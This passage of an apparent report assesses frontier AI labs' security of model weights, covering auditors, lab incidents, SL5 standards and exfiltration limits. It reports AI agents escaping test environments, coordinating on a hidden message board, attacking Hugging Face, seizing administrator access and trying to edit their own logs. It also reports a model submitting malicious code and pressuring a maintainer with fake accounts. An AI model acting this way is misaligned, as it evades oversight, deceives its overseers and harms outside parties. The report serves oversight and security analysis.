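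Job advertisements are harder to interpret. A lab that advertises for someone to set up an insider-threat programme probably lacks one, but a lab that advertises for a tenth member of an existing team may be ahead of its rivals. A senior security job that stays open for a year is more revealing. The lab may be unable to find anyone suitable, or unwilling to pay enough.

Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. The terms specify which systems participants may attack, how much the company pays and whether participants may publish what they find. If many skilled people tried to reach a dummy copy of the weights for a large reward and none succeeded, that would be good evidence of security. A bounty that covers only the public website provides no evidence about the weights. Even a generous bounty excludes most of what a spy would do, such as bribing staff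 or entering the building.

Whistleblowers can supply evidence that a lab would not publish. A dated internal document listing unrepaired security gaps would outweigh the lab's press releases. One employee's account without documents is much weaker, because the employee may exaggerate out of a grievance or may work on a research team and not know what the security team does. The absence of whistleblowers is little evidence that a lab is secure, since employees may stay silent to protect their careers and shares, and some are bound by confidentiality agreements.

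### The case for secrecy and the ways round it

Labs have a serious argument for secrecy, since details of their networks and unfixed weaknesses would help attackers. A state could use even an accurate security rating to estimate how large an operation it needs. Each reviewer with an account at the lab adds to the danger, because a spy could bribe or impersonate them.

The argument for secrecy is weakest for general facts, such as how many people can copy the weights. A state that has recruited an employee may already know these facts, and keeping them secret would then hide them only from the public.

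A lab can also give outsiders useful evidence without revealing details that would help attackers. It could admit examiners with government security clearances, who can compare its defences with classified information about real attackers and publish only their conclusion. The public would have to trust the examiners, but at least they would not be employees of the lab.

A redacted report is more useful if an outsider has read the full text and can say whether the missing parts matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, begins by stating that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. In its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) listed the public and non-public evidence separately, so readers could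 see how much they had to take on trust.

Confirmation by a third party may be enough to establish a single fact. For example, a lab could state that no more than 20 people can copy the weights, and an auditor could confirm this from the access records without publishing their names.

### Examiners who stay at the lab

A reviewer who visits once a year sees the lab when it has prepared for the visit, and may miss a change made the following week. Examiners who work there permanently could watch controls in everyday use. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and urged other labs to do the same. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

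On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving the AI safety evaluator METR access to its internal systems. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff got company hardware, a place to work and almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic gave up any veto over their published risk analysis. The lack of a veto is a clear improvement on the terms of the October review. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) said the arrangement raised questions about independent oversight.

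In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) had already argued that METR could not do what a bank supervisor does, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to decline the audit. These are good reasons to discount METR's favourable findings, but they make its unfavourable ones more convincing, because people seldom criticise their friends' employer without cause.

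Government bodies can lose access too. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that Britain's AI Security Institute will resume pre-release testing of models after a White House hold.

Several US proposals would give examiners a legal right to work inside AI companies. One of them, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a plan from November, would place federal examiners permanently inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and models and would test, among other things, whether the safeguards protect each model from theft. Government agencies would first have six months to publish a scale of hazard levels, with required safeguards for each. The plan follows the example of oversight at nuclear plants and large banks, and of the Pentagon staff who oversee work inside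 weapons factories.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) also wants government examiners to come first. Under its blueprint, the federal government would set binding standards and its examiners would check that each developer met them. Accredited private verifiers would help only later, once the market for them was strong enough that the companies under review could not win them over.

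The FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, would use private verifiers from the beginning. According to a summary by Trahan's office (2026), the government would license the verifiers, and each very large developer would have to retain one for ongoing assessment, with access to unredacted material. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* gives the thresholds as $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, which would cover roughly five companies. Smaller developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending would need an annual independent audit.

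Private verifiers might be easier to recruit than civil servants, but they would depend on the labs for business, which is the problem ARI wants to avoid. Federal examiners would not depend on the labs, but if they reported only to the government, outsiders might learn little that would help them judge a lab's claim. The White House has not published the details of its framework for reviewing frontier models, and according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026), a non-profit has sued to obtain it.

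Other critics doubt that third-party audits are feasible yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, objected that one proposed framework relied on such audits although neither the evaluation methods nor a body of certified assessors existed yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk of auditing the risk of losing control of AI, because labs do not make standardised claims about this risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute.

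This objection is much weaker for weight security up to SL3. An examiner could already count the accounts that can copy the weights, search for forgotten copies and time the updates, because RAND has published numbers to compare the results with. SL4 and SL5 would be harder to examine, since experts still disagree about what those levels require.

### Questions to put to a lab

An outsider who cannot send in examiners can still ask a lab what evidence supports its claim. The lab can answer such questions without helping an attacker much.

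| Question | What a good answer contains |
|---|---|
| Who last tested the protection of your weights, and what could they see? | The testers' names, the dates, the systems covered and the kind of accounts they received |
| Did they try to take a copy? | Whether they reached a dummy file, how far they got and when your staff noticed |
| What did the test leave out? | Named exclusions, such as bribery, suppliers or the training cluster |
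| Who could change or block the report? | The contract terms, and a statement by the reviewers on whether redactions affected their conclusions |
| Which SL3 controls do you lack? | A list of types of control, with a substitute or a completion date for each, confirmed by a reviewer |
| How long do you take to repair serious findings? | The number found and still open, and the typical repair time |
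| What could your last model under test reach outside its sandbox? | The permitted connections, and the name of whoever checked that no others existed |
| If you say that a level is impossible, who agrees? | The missing component, and an outside engineer who has examined the problem and will say so publicly |

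## What security incidents at the labs show

A break-in can reveal weaknesses that neither a lab nor its auditors knew about. Readers can better judge how hard each incident was to prevent by asking which control would have stopped it, how old and expensive that control is, and whether the attacker needed rare skill. News coverage tends to focus on who the victim was and whether an AI did the hacking, but those details are little help in judging this.

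If a cheap, decades-old measure would have kept out an ordinary attacker, the lab's basic security was weak. An incident supports the claim that frontier models cannot feasibly be secured if no known measure would have worked, or only one that would have halted the lab's research. Many incidents fall between these two cases.

The incidents that become public are a small and unrepresentative sample. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

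### Three researchers and a help forum

On 25 July 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, the small Indian firm that CBS News covered in September, got into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. They say in *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) that they combined two flaws. The first was in an image-processing program on OpenAI's public help forum, which a company called Discourse hosts, and it gave them control of the forum. The second was in the system for signing in to the forum with an OpenAI account, and it let whoever controlled the forum take over the accounts of people who logged in there.

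Some employees had connected their ChatGPT accounts to OpenAI's internal code. The researchers proposed a harmless change to the company's main code repository to prove they could reach it, then stopped. They say they took care not to learn anything sensitive. They might also have been able to reach connected services such as email. Nobody reported that the researchers had reached model weights.

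The picture flaw is a poor example of neglected updates, because a company that promptly installed every official security update could still have had it. The program's developers had changed the faulty code the year before, but Trent (2026) explains in *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did* that nobody had treated the change as a security fix, so it never reached the version on the forum.

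The sign-in flaw reflects worse on OpenAI than the picture flaw does. Security engineers have long tried to prevent a break-in at a low-value site, such as a help forum, from giving attackers access to high-value accounts. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the first report, so the repair can't have been very difficult. Trent calls the whole episode a failure that a competent security programme should routinely have prevented. That seems fair for the sign-in flaw but harsh for the picture flaw.

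The attack took more skill than its speed and cost suggest. The researchers reached the code less than 72 hours after their first discovery, and Kanchwala reports in *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* that they spent under $3,000 on AI. But the three are specialists who had started studying frontier labs a few months earlier and had examined the forum's software before. Anthropic's Claude found that the picture program lacked certain fixes, but people chose the target and worked out where to look.

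Three skilled people with a few months and a small budget fall between OC2 and OC3 on RAND's scale, so SL3 should stop them from taking model weights. The break-in shows that outsiders could get an employee's access, which SL3's defences have to withstand, but it doesn't show that they could have taken the weights.

OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500 for the flaw on its side only, noting that its bug bounty explicitly excluded testing of the forum. A company has good reason to put another firm's systems off limits, but the exclusion left honest researchers without permission to test a route to OpenAI's source code that criminals could still try.

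### Salary records and a meeting room

Anthropic had a similar dispute in October. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), researchers at the security start-up Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. It said the intruders had not reached model weights, source code or conversations, and accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking its bug bounty rules. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

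The two accounts don't conflict about the weights, which matter most here, since Cathedral's reported claims did not include them. If Anthropic keeps its business software well separated from the weights, that separation may have protected them. But Cathedral's agents may never have tried to cross it, in which case the incident provides no evidence about whether the separation works.

The intrusion could still put the weights at risk indirectly, because salary records and private messages would help a foreign intelligence service decide which employees to approach. The relevant control is limiting what each supplier's software can see. Companies have done this for many years, though it makes their tools less convenient. Cathedral's speed suggests that AI agents now supply much of the skill such an attack needs, though professional researchers directed them.

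A third case involved no hacking. On 9 October, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room (TechSpot, *OpenAI employee arrested*, 2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI said it saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights.

If the accusation is true, the engineer needed a staff badge and very little skill. Governments and companies have searched meeting rooms for hidden microphones for decades, and the searches mainly take staff time. The case would be evidence about how well OpenAI protects its plans and research ideas, which people discuss in meetings. It would be little evidence about how well the company protects its model weights, which a microphone can't record.

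### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a freely available set of hacking exercises, broke out and attacked Hugging Face. The sequence of events reflects less well on OpenAI than its description of "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), which suggests that ordinary defences would not have been enough.

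Weeks before the attack, the agents worked together to exploit a flaw in a third-party file-storage program that supported OpenAI's tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). They also improvised a message board, and METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on it. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to agents using the board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop.

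The first recorded actions against Hugging Face came twelve days later. On 10 July, according to Business Standard (2026), an agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. The next day agents found a flaw that let them read files on Hugging Face's systems, and by METR's count about 700 agents joined the attack. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions over two and a half days. OpenAI said the incident involved four accounts on four services in all (Axios, *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026).

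Several long-established security measures could have prevented or shortened the attack. An isolated test network would have given the agents far less to exploit. Staff could also have read the agents' messages to one another. Clément Delangue, head of Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) that analysing agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring" and that he was not sure why frontier labs didn't do it.

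The missed alarm is the clearest avoidable failure. *Machine Speed is a lie*, a post by MalwareTech, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry computer worm in 2017, argues that companies most often fail when their tools detect an intruder but nobody acts in time. The post cites figures from the security company CrowdStrike that put the average time criminals took in 2025 to get from their first foothold to another machine or to higher access at 29 minutes. OpenAI had twelve days to act, and stopping the test would have taken up some research time but required no new technology. In fairness to the staff on call, strange network activity is easier to dismiss when the agents are supposed to be hacking something.

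But the agents also did things that few human attackers could, such as finding new flaws and sharing them among hundreds of copies. OpenAI had left some systems unsecured, but its agents also broke through defenses that were in place. Between 13 and 19 July, they used what OpenAI called "a series of creative exploits" to gain full administrator access to one of its research clusters, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*.

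The agents also repeatedly tried to edit the logs of their own actions, mostly without success. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI, relied on an OpenAI model to analyse thousands of pages of transcripts, and could not rule out that it had misled them. Reading the logs is therefore a good control only if the logs are accurate and the reader is trustworthy.

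OpenAI's early explanation of the motive was also wrong or at least incomplete. The company said in July that the models had broken in to get the answers to the test. METR found that the models had already worked out how to derive the answers. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they wrongly expected it to check their methods. Outsiders have reason to treat a lab's first account of an incident as provisional.

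Nobody has reported that the agents copied their own weights out of OpenAI. But METR's investigation did not cover what the agents did with their administrator access, and OpenAI has said little about it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Platformer, thinks the public evidence is consistent with the agents having taken their weights, though he doubts they did. OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty by letting outside investigators examine the records from that week.

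### Internet access by mistake and by choice

At the end of July, Anthropic confirmed that its models had broken into three organisations during security tests. Kelley (2026), in *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing*, reports that three Claude models had unintended internet access and that each took a different approach to hacking outside systems. The cause was a misconfigured outside test environment.

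The models needed some skill to break into the three organisations, but they needed none to get online. A tester can check in minutes whether a machine can reach the internet, and can automate the check. The secret government networks in RAND's report use such checks, which regularly find accidental connections. A single wrong setting is therefore understandable, but running a hacking test without checking for one is harder to excuse.

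*OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that incidents at all three labs involved one testing vendor. If the vendor made the same mistake for all three, the incidents are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. They still suggest that several labs trusted the vendor's isolation without checking it well enough themselves.

In a July test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm had resulted. The model's safeguards against hacking were switched off, so the incident is poor evidence of how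 the model would treat an ordinary customer.

The institute had decided not to have a barrier, so none failed here. It could have used either of two old methods. Building a copy of the software project on a closed network would have made the test less realistic, and requiring a person to approve everything the model tried to publish would have made it slower.

When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that its target was a real, unrelated person. When asked separately, though, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. A tester therefore can't rely on instructions, or on the model's apparent understanding of them, in place of a barrier.

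Testing online can give a lab better information, because a model that can tell its surroundings are fake may behave better than it would in the outside world. Newer Claude models in the institute's replays more often said that they were being tested. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that labs and security firms began to reconsider their testing methods in August, after models from at least three firms had escaped. A lab can reasonably choose to test online for this reason, but it can't then cite a resulting escape as evidence that nobody can contain the model.

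### What the labs changed afterwards

Within a month of confirming the three break-ins, Anthropic committed to testing its models in sandboxes disconnected from the internet by default, which Martin noted was long-standing practice elsewhere. So neither a missing technique nor a long lead time can explain why Anthropic had not done this earlier. Perhaps it had not thought the risk serious enough, had not checked its supplier, or had preferred the convenience and realism of connected tests. Any of these choices might have seemed reasonable before July.

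However, "by default" allows exceptions. In October Anthropic disclosed, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, so some of them must still have been online after August. It could announce a new default in weeks, but finding every test that needed changing took longer.

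OpenAI's response disrupted its own work more. It deactivated and encrypted the model at the centre of the Hugging Face attack and cut off researchers' access to it. According to Cyber Security News, it also paused major work on reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success, and began to add tighter network controls, stronger sandboxes and stricter limits on access to model weights. If OpenAI could tighten access to the weights in August, its security in July was not as strong as it could have been.

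The speed of a repair is better evidence about what is technically possible than about what a lab would have to give up to sustain that effort. After a scandal, managers move staff from other work and accept delays they would normally refuse. A lab that worked this way all year might fall behind its competitors.

### Would known controls have been enough?

In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Lawfare, 2026), Satya Thallam argues that the tests failed because the test environments were faulty, not because the models outsmarted the people running them. He thinks security standards that are years old would have prevented these failures. He takes no position on whether the newest models are as dangerous as their makers say, because he thinks the labs should have done the same things either way. He also suggests that Congress could require companies to report incidents, which would give outsiders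 a less selective sample of them.

Matt Hartman, a former senior official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, told Johnson that "we should not accept harmful AI behavior as inevitable or unmanageable". He listed measures such as monitoring what agents do, restricting their permissions and detecting unusual behaviour. Martin objects to the labs' chief executives presenting rogue AI as inevitable. On this view, people who call the problem unprecedented give the labs an excuse to skip precautions that every security team knows.

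People at and around the labs reply that capable models make small mistakes more dangerous. A human intruder may overlook a forgotten connection or give up after a few days, but hundreds of agents can try every way in at once and tell one another which ones work. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, expects that within six months frontier agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that "no lab has a robust solution" to these problems. However, Perez was talking mainly about making models behave well, and a lab can contain a badly behaved model without fixing its behavior.

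The table shows how well each view fits the six cases. The judgements about controls were made in hindsight, and the recording device is still only alleged.

| Incident | Control likely to have stopped it | Age and main cost | Rare skill needed? | Which view fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacktron and OpenAI | A sign-in system that keeps a hacked forum from opening staff accounts | Old principle; modest engineering | Yes, partly supplied by AI | Both |
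| Cathedral and Anthropic | Tighter limits on what suppliers' software can reach | Old; less convenient tools | Some, largely supplied by AI | Both |
| Alleged recording device at OpenAI | Regular searches of meeting rooms | Decades old; staff time | No | Known controls |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | A fully isolated network, or stopping the test in June | Old; slower research | Yes, supplied by the agents | Both |
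| Claude and three organisations | A check that test machines cannot reach the internet | Old; very cheap | Not to get online | Known controls |
| Claude and the UK institute's test | A closed copy of the target, or human approval of each post | Old; less realistic or slower tests | Not to get online | Known controls |

The incidents support Thallam, Hartman and Martin, since every row of the table involves an old control. But Thallam's version of the argument is too strong for the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's environment was faulty, but its agents also found and exploited new flaws, so it is fair to say they outsmarted their keepers.

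Hindsight also makes the controls look easier to get right than they were. After an incident, it is easy to name the measure that would have stopped it, but the lab had to get thousands of measures right without knowing which one would matter.

A calculation shows how both sides can be right. Suppose a lab has 50 barriers, each with a 2 per cent chance of a mistake that would let an intruder in. If an ordinary attacker notices one mistake in ten, the chance of a break-in is about 10 per cent. If a team of AI agents notices nine in ten, the chance is about 60 per cent, although the lab is as careful as before. To get back to 10 per cent, the lab would have to reduce its mistakes from 1 barrier in 50 to about 1 in 450.

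The numbers are invented, and real attacks often need several mistakes in a row. But the calculation suggests that the lab now needs the same kinds of control as before, applied about nine times as reliably, and the last few mistakes are usually the hardest to find. So it can be true both that known controls would have stopped an incident and that ordinary care is no longer enough.

The lab can also use AI to look for its own mistakes. If its agents found and repaired eight of every nine before an attacker arrived, the risk in this example would return to about 10 per cent. Hacktron's AI bill of under $3,000 shows how little such a search can cost. A lab can also search systems that outsiders have no permission to touch. However, repairing a flaw often takes longer than finding it.

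MalwareTech cites a test in which the UK AI Security Institute had Anthropic's Mythos Preview attack a simulated company network that was deliberately vulnerable and had no active defenders. The model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. MalwareTech estimates that each attempt cost between $2,500 and $12,500. The institute recommended applying updates, controlling access and keeping good logs.

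This supports the case for old controls less than it may seem. The model's success rate was still rising when its computing budget ran out, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. OpenAI's agents then broke into a real company's live systems in July. MalwareTech's broader point still holds, because it doesn't depend on AI being a weak attacker. More than twenty years ago, worms were already spreading faster than any person could react, and defenders stopped them by reducing the number of powerful accounts and connections between machines in advance.

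### What easy failures prove

In mid-2026, two of the leading labs had gaps in ordinary security, some of which were easy to fix. A lab can't use these six incidents to argue that containment or protection against small groups of attackers is infeasible. It could still argue that reliable containment will become infeasible as models improve, but it would need a case in which a model escaped from a properly isolated and monitored test, and none of the six is one.

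The incidents are also evidence of how well the labs could defend against a state now. If three researchers could get into OpenAI employees' accounts, an intelligence service probably could too. That access would give it a starting point for an attack on the weights, but not the weights themselves.

The incidents provide almost no evidence about whether a lab that tried to stop a state could do so. The intruders found easy routes, so they never had to attempt harder ones, such as recruiting an administrator or tampering with hardware before delivery. Nobody learned how well a determined lab could block those. As far as anyone has reported, neither Hacktron nor Cathedral made a serious attempt to copy the weights.

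The incidents share causes, such as haste and reliance on suppliers, so it would also be a mistake to count each one as fresh evidence against the labs' claim about states. Two of them hardly concern the protection of weights. Once it is clear that the labs neglected some basics, further examples add very little. In the worked example on likelihood ratios, a missing baseline control multiplied the odds that the claim was true by 0.67. Applying that factor six times, starting from even odds, would give the claim only an 8 per cent chance of being true, which is lower than the incidents justify.

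## Testing whether protection against states can be built

None of the six incidents involved a lab that was trying hard to stop a state. To judge whether such a lab could succeed, an outsider has to look at what SL4 and SL5 require, which of the required parts exist, and how well similar defences have held up elsewhere.

### Why a top state operation is hard to stop

A lab can encrypt its weights while they are stored or sent over a network, but it has to decrypt them to run the model. Methods exist for computing on encrypted numbers, but according to Anthropic's paper on confidential inference, they are not yet practical for AI at scale. A machine therefore holds readable weights for as long as it is serving customers.

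A lab also depends on many things it didn't make. Brundage notes that each company combines products, data, hardware and code from many sources, and that all of it keeps changing. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, the IFP proposal for a national programme, Nevo adds that a leading lab's code can run to billions of lines. No security team can check that much by hand.

Only the attacker will know about some of the flaws in this code. OpenSSL, which most of the internet uses to secure its connections, had 21 publicly reported high-severity flaws in nine years, and RAND expects capable attackers to know of several unreported flaws at any time. Installing updates promptly doesn't help against unreported flaws, because nobody has written the updates yet. Even if a state can't break into the software, it can still bribe or threaten an employee, or get its own agent hired.

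RAND assumes that individual defences will fail, so it calls for four independent layers at SL4 and eight at SL5. Suppose an OC5 attacker has an even chance of beating each layer. Four layers would stop it about 94 per cent of the time, and eight more than 99 per cent. But these figures hold only if the layers fail independently. If there were also a 5 per cent chance that the attacker had tampered with a chip on which all eight depend, the chance of failure would rise from 0.4 per cent to more than 5 per cent. Suppliers and staff are such a problem at SL5 because they can bypass several layers at once.

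### How long a model takes to leave

One defence is a device on the network cable that can limit how much data leaves, whoever is sending it. It doesn't require the lab to find every flaw or spot every spy.

Brundage conservatively guesses that a frontier model has a trillion parameters, which would take up two terabytes at two bytes each. The table shows how long a thief would need to send out the full file or a copy compressed to a tenth of its size. RAND advises defenders to plan for an effective size no larger than that tenth.

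| Outgoing data rate | Full model (2 terabytes) | Squeezed copy (200 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second, a fast server link | 27 minutes | Under 3 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second, a good home connection | 44 hours | 4 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 19 days |
| 10 kilobits a second | 51 years | 5 years |
| 400 kilobytes an hour, one of RAND's examples | 571 years | 57 years |

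Limiting output also restricts useful work, which has to leave through the same cable. To stop a thief who controls the whole allowance from getting the compressed copy out within two years, a lab would have to limit all output to about 3.2 kilobytes a second, or roughly 800 tokens a second at four characters each. If the model writes 50 tokens a second for each user, only 16 people or programs could receive its answers at once.

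A popular product sends out far more data. A service that writes 100 billion tokens a day, for example, sends out about 400 gigabytes. A thief who could hide stolen data in 1 per cent of that traffic would have the full model in 500 days, or the compressed copy in 50. The lab would have to rely on monitoring to catch the thief, because an output limit low enough to prevent the theft would make the service unusable.

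Data limits can therefore protect an unreleased model much better than one with millions of users. If RAND's experts had different uses in mind, this may explain some of their heated disagreement about whether such limits work.

The limiting device is simple compared with most of SL5, but it limits only one cable. If a lab keeps the same model at five sites, a thief with access to all of them can take a different fifth from each and steal the whole model in a fifth of the time. Two terabytes also fit on a memory card, so the lab has to control what people carry in and out.

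### The draft SL5 standard

The most detailed public plan for SL5 is a draft by Thiergart and colleagues, dated March 2026 and released in May. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that began in March 2025 and now has about 100 people on its technical side, including security engineers from frontier labs. They thank OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, and Anthropic's deputy head of security, Jason Clinton, among others, for contributions, though the two do not necessarily endorse the whole draft.

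The draft assumes an OC5 attacker who may also use access that a state has built up over decades. It covers both theft and sabotage, such as slipping poisoned data into a model's training. Its main use case is a lab whose models are close to doing AI research without people. According to the draft, such a lab would get more and more of its value from its models' internal research and less from selling access to them.

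In this use case, the protected network doesn't have to serve customers or connect to anything outside, which makes the engineering much easier. The draft therefore can't show that a lab could serve the public from a network secured to SL5, and a company can say that it cannot protect a mass-market model from a top state operation without contradicting the draft.

The first version contains only measures that a lab must begin years ahead, such as secure buildings, special chips and a programme for vetting staff. Putting these first makes sense, because a lab can shorten its deadline for updates in a month but can't add a security feature to a chip already in production. Nobody could audit a lab against the draft today, because most ordinary SL5 controls will come in later versions and the draft doesn't yet specify how low the limit on outgoing data should be.

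#### Networks and buildings

The design has an isolated network with smaller, stricter "weight enclaves" inside it. An enclave contains only machines that need the weights, and they run only code the lab has tested and digitally signed. Researchers may not write and run code there interactively. Experiments designed by an AI model run outside the enclave on confined machines.

Each enclave must fit in a single facility, and any transfer above the data limit must travel on encrypted drives. These rules might make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could exchange their updates once a day by courier.

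The buildings follow US rules for rooms where intelligence staff handle their most sensitive material. They have almost no windows and contain no wireless devices. Double doors stop one person from slipping in behind another, and the buildings are shielded against the electromagnetic signals that computers give off. Governments have built such rooms for decades, so this is among the most mature parts of the plan, although an AI data centre is much bigger and hotter than an ordinary secure room.

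#### Chips that guard the weights

Confidential computing is less mature. It is meant to ensure that an AI chip decrypts the weights only inside itself and blocks access even from the computer that controls it. RAND included it in its SL4 benchmark, but it was not ready for production in mid-2024, so a lab could not then have bought everything on the SL4 list either. RAND expected a solution in the near term.

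Two years later, Nvidia's Blackwell chips have some of the features, but they rely partly on the security of the host computer's processor. The commercial designs also aren't meant to withstand physical attacks on the chip. An intruder might also be able to leak the weights by combining several permitted operations. Researchers have built a prototype that checks the order of operations, and a lab could also restrict its chips to larger blocks of code that it has checked as a whole. Nobody has shown that either approach can handle everything a frontier lab does.

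RAND also recommended research on a sealed device that would run a model without releasing its weights. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), a research agenda, still proposed such hardware and called protecting weights from top-tier attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security.

#### Staff and suppliers

The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. People at higher levels must report foreign contacts, give notice of travel and accept restrictions after they leave. Only people at the top level may enter the secure area without an escort, and even they may not enter alone.

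A two-person rule helps most when few people have access. Suppose a state has a 2 per cent chance of recruiting any one employee. If 20 people can approve a copy, the state has a 33 per cent chance of recruiting at least one of them, but only a 6 per cent chance of recruiting at least two. With 100 people, the chance of recruiting at least two rises to about 60 per cent. The recruits would still have to arrange to work together, but the example shows why some of RAND's experts wanted to reduce access to a few dozen people.

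Supply-chain protections include inspecting parts for tampering, testing a sample of chips and encrypting long-distance links with two devices from different makers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. These methods are established, but they may miss a well-hidden change. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who alters a chip during manufacture could bypass every other protection. Buying from several makers would reduce that risk, but there is little choice of maker for the most advanced AI chips.

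The draft gives unusually specific examples of what "not without a state's help" could mean. The government can vet people using information that companies cannot lawfully obtain. It also controls access to the strongest approved encryption devices and to a trusted chip-making programme, neither of which an ordinary private company can use. Anyone assessing a lab's claim that it needs a government's help could ask whether the lab has applied for these.

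#### What the draft leaves unsolved

Thiergart and colleagues list three main open questions: whether private vetting is good enough, whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a top state, and whether anyone can reliably detect data designed to corrupt a model. They say that the best available defences against such data are not enough to stop sophisticated attackers and that breakthroughs are necessary.

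Only the corrupted-data problem clearly fits the description "no known technique", and it threatens a model's behaviour more directly than the secrecy of its weights. A lab could cope with insecure links by keeping everything on one site, though this would hinder its research. The problem with the chips may only be that they will arrive too late.

Outsiders would also have to take a lab's word for it if the lab certified itself as SL5. In government, an official approves a secure facility, but the draft lets a company's own security chief do so and acknowledges that this may provide less assurance.

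### Estimates of the time needed

Published estimates of how soon protection against states could be built range from "today" to five years, partly because they cover different things. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that SL5 would take perhaps five years of research and development. Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, wrote in 2025 that the US was "years away" and proposed a two-to-three-year national effort.

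| Source and date | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Some measures may take years | SL5 in general |
| Thiergart, May 2025 | Within three years | The option of SL5 for US labs |
| Nevo, 2025 | Two to three years of national effort | The option of SL5, with government help |
| *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* | Perhaps five years | Research and development for SL5 |
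| Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | 2028 or 2029, plus up to six months to switch it on | Research and training without customers |
| RAND, August 2026 | Construction can start with proven technology | Running finished models only |

Most of these are targets, and they come from a small circle of people who know one another's work, so their rough agreement is weak evidence. Thiergart's target also moved within ten months from May 2028 at the latest to "2028/2029".

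RAND's August report is the most optimistic. In its design, one-way devices called data diodes control the traffic, and engineers mathematically prove that key components behave as intended. But the sites would have limited connections, fixed software and few visitors, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A lab could not train its next model there. RAND advises beginning detailed design and prototypes, so the design is still unproven in a working building.

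Even so, the report weakens any blanket claim that SL5 is impossible. Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility or security plan would let anyone fully use a frontier model while defending it from a top state operation, but there is now a plan for part of that task.

The deadline remains a serious obstacle. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated AI researchers by 2028, so the models that most need SL5 could arrive before it is ready, even if everything goes to plan. *When the world's at stake*, in War on the Rocks, also contrasts the years that secure sites take with the months in which models advance. A lab that says there isn't enough time should be able to show that it has at least started, for example by naming the security features it has requested from its chip supplier.

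The delay is partly due to underinvestment, and not only at the labs. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the US think tank IAPS, describes important defences against states as underfunded, including ways to stop chips from leaking secrets through their emissions or power use. NIST published its first draft analysis of security gaps in AI data centres, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, only in July 2026.

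### Brundage's case and the case against

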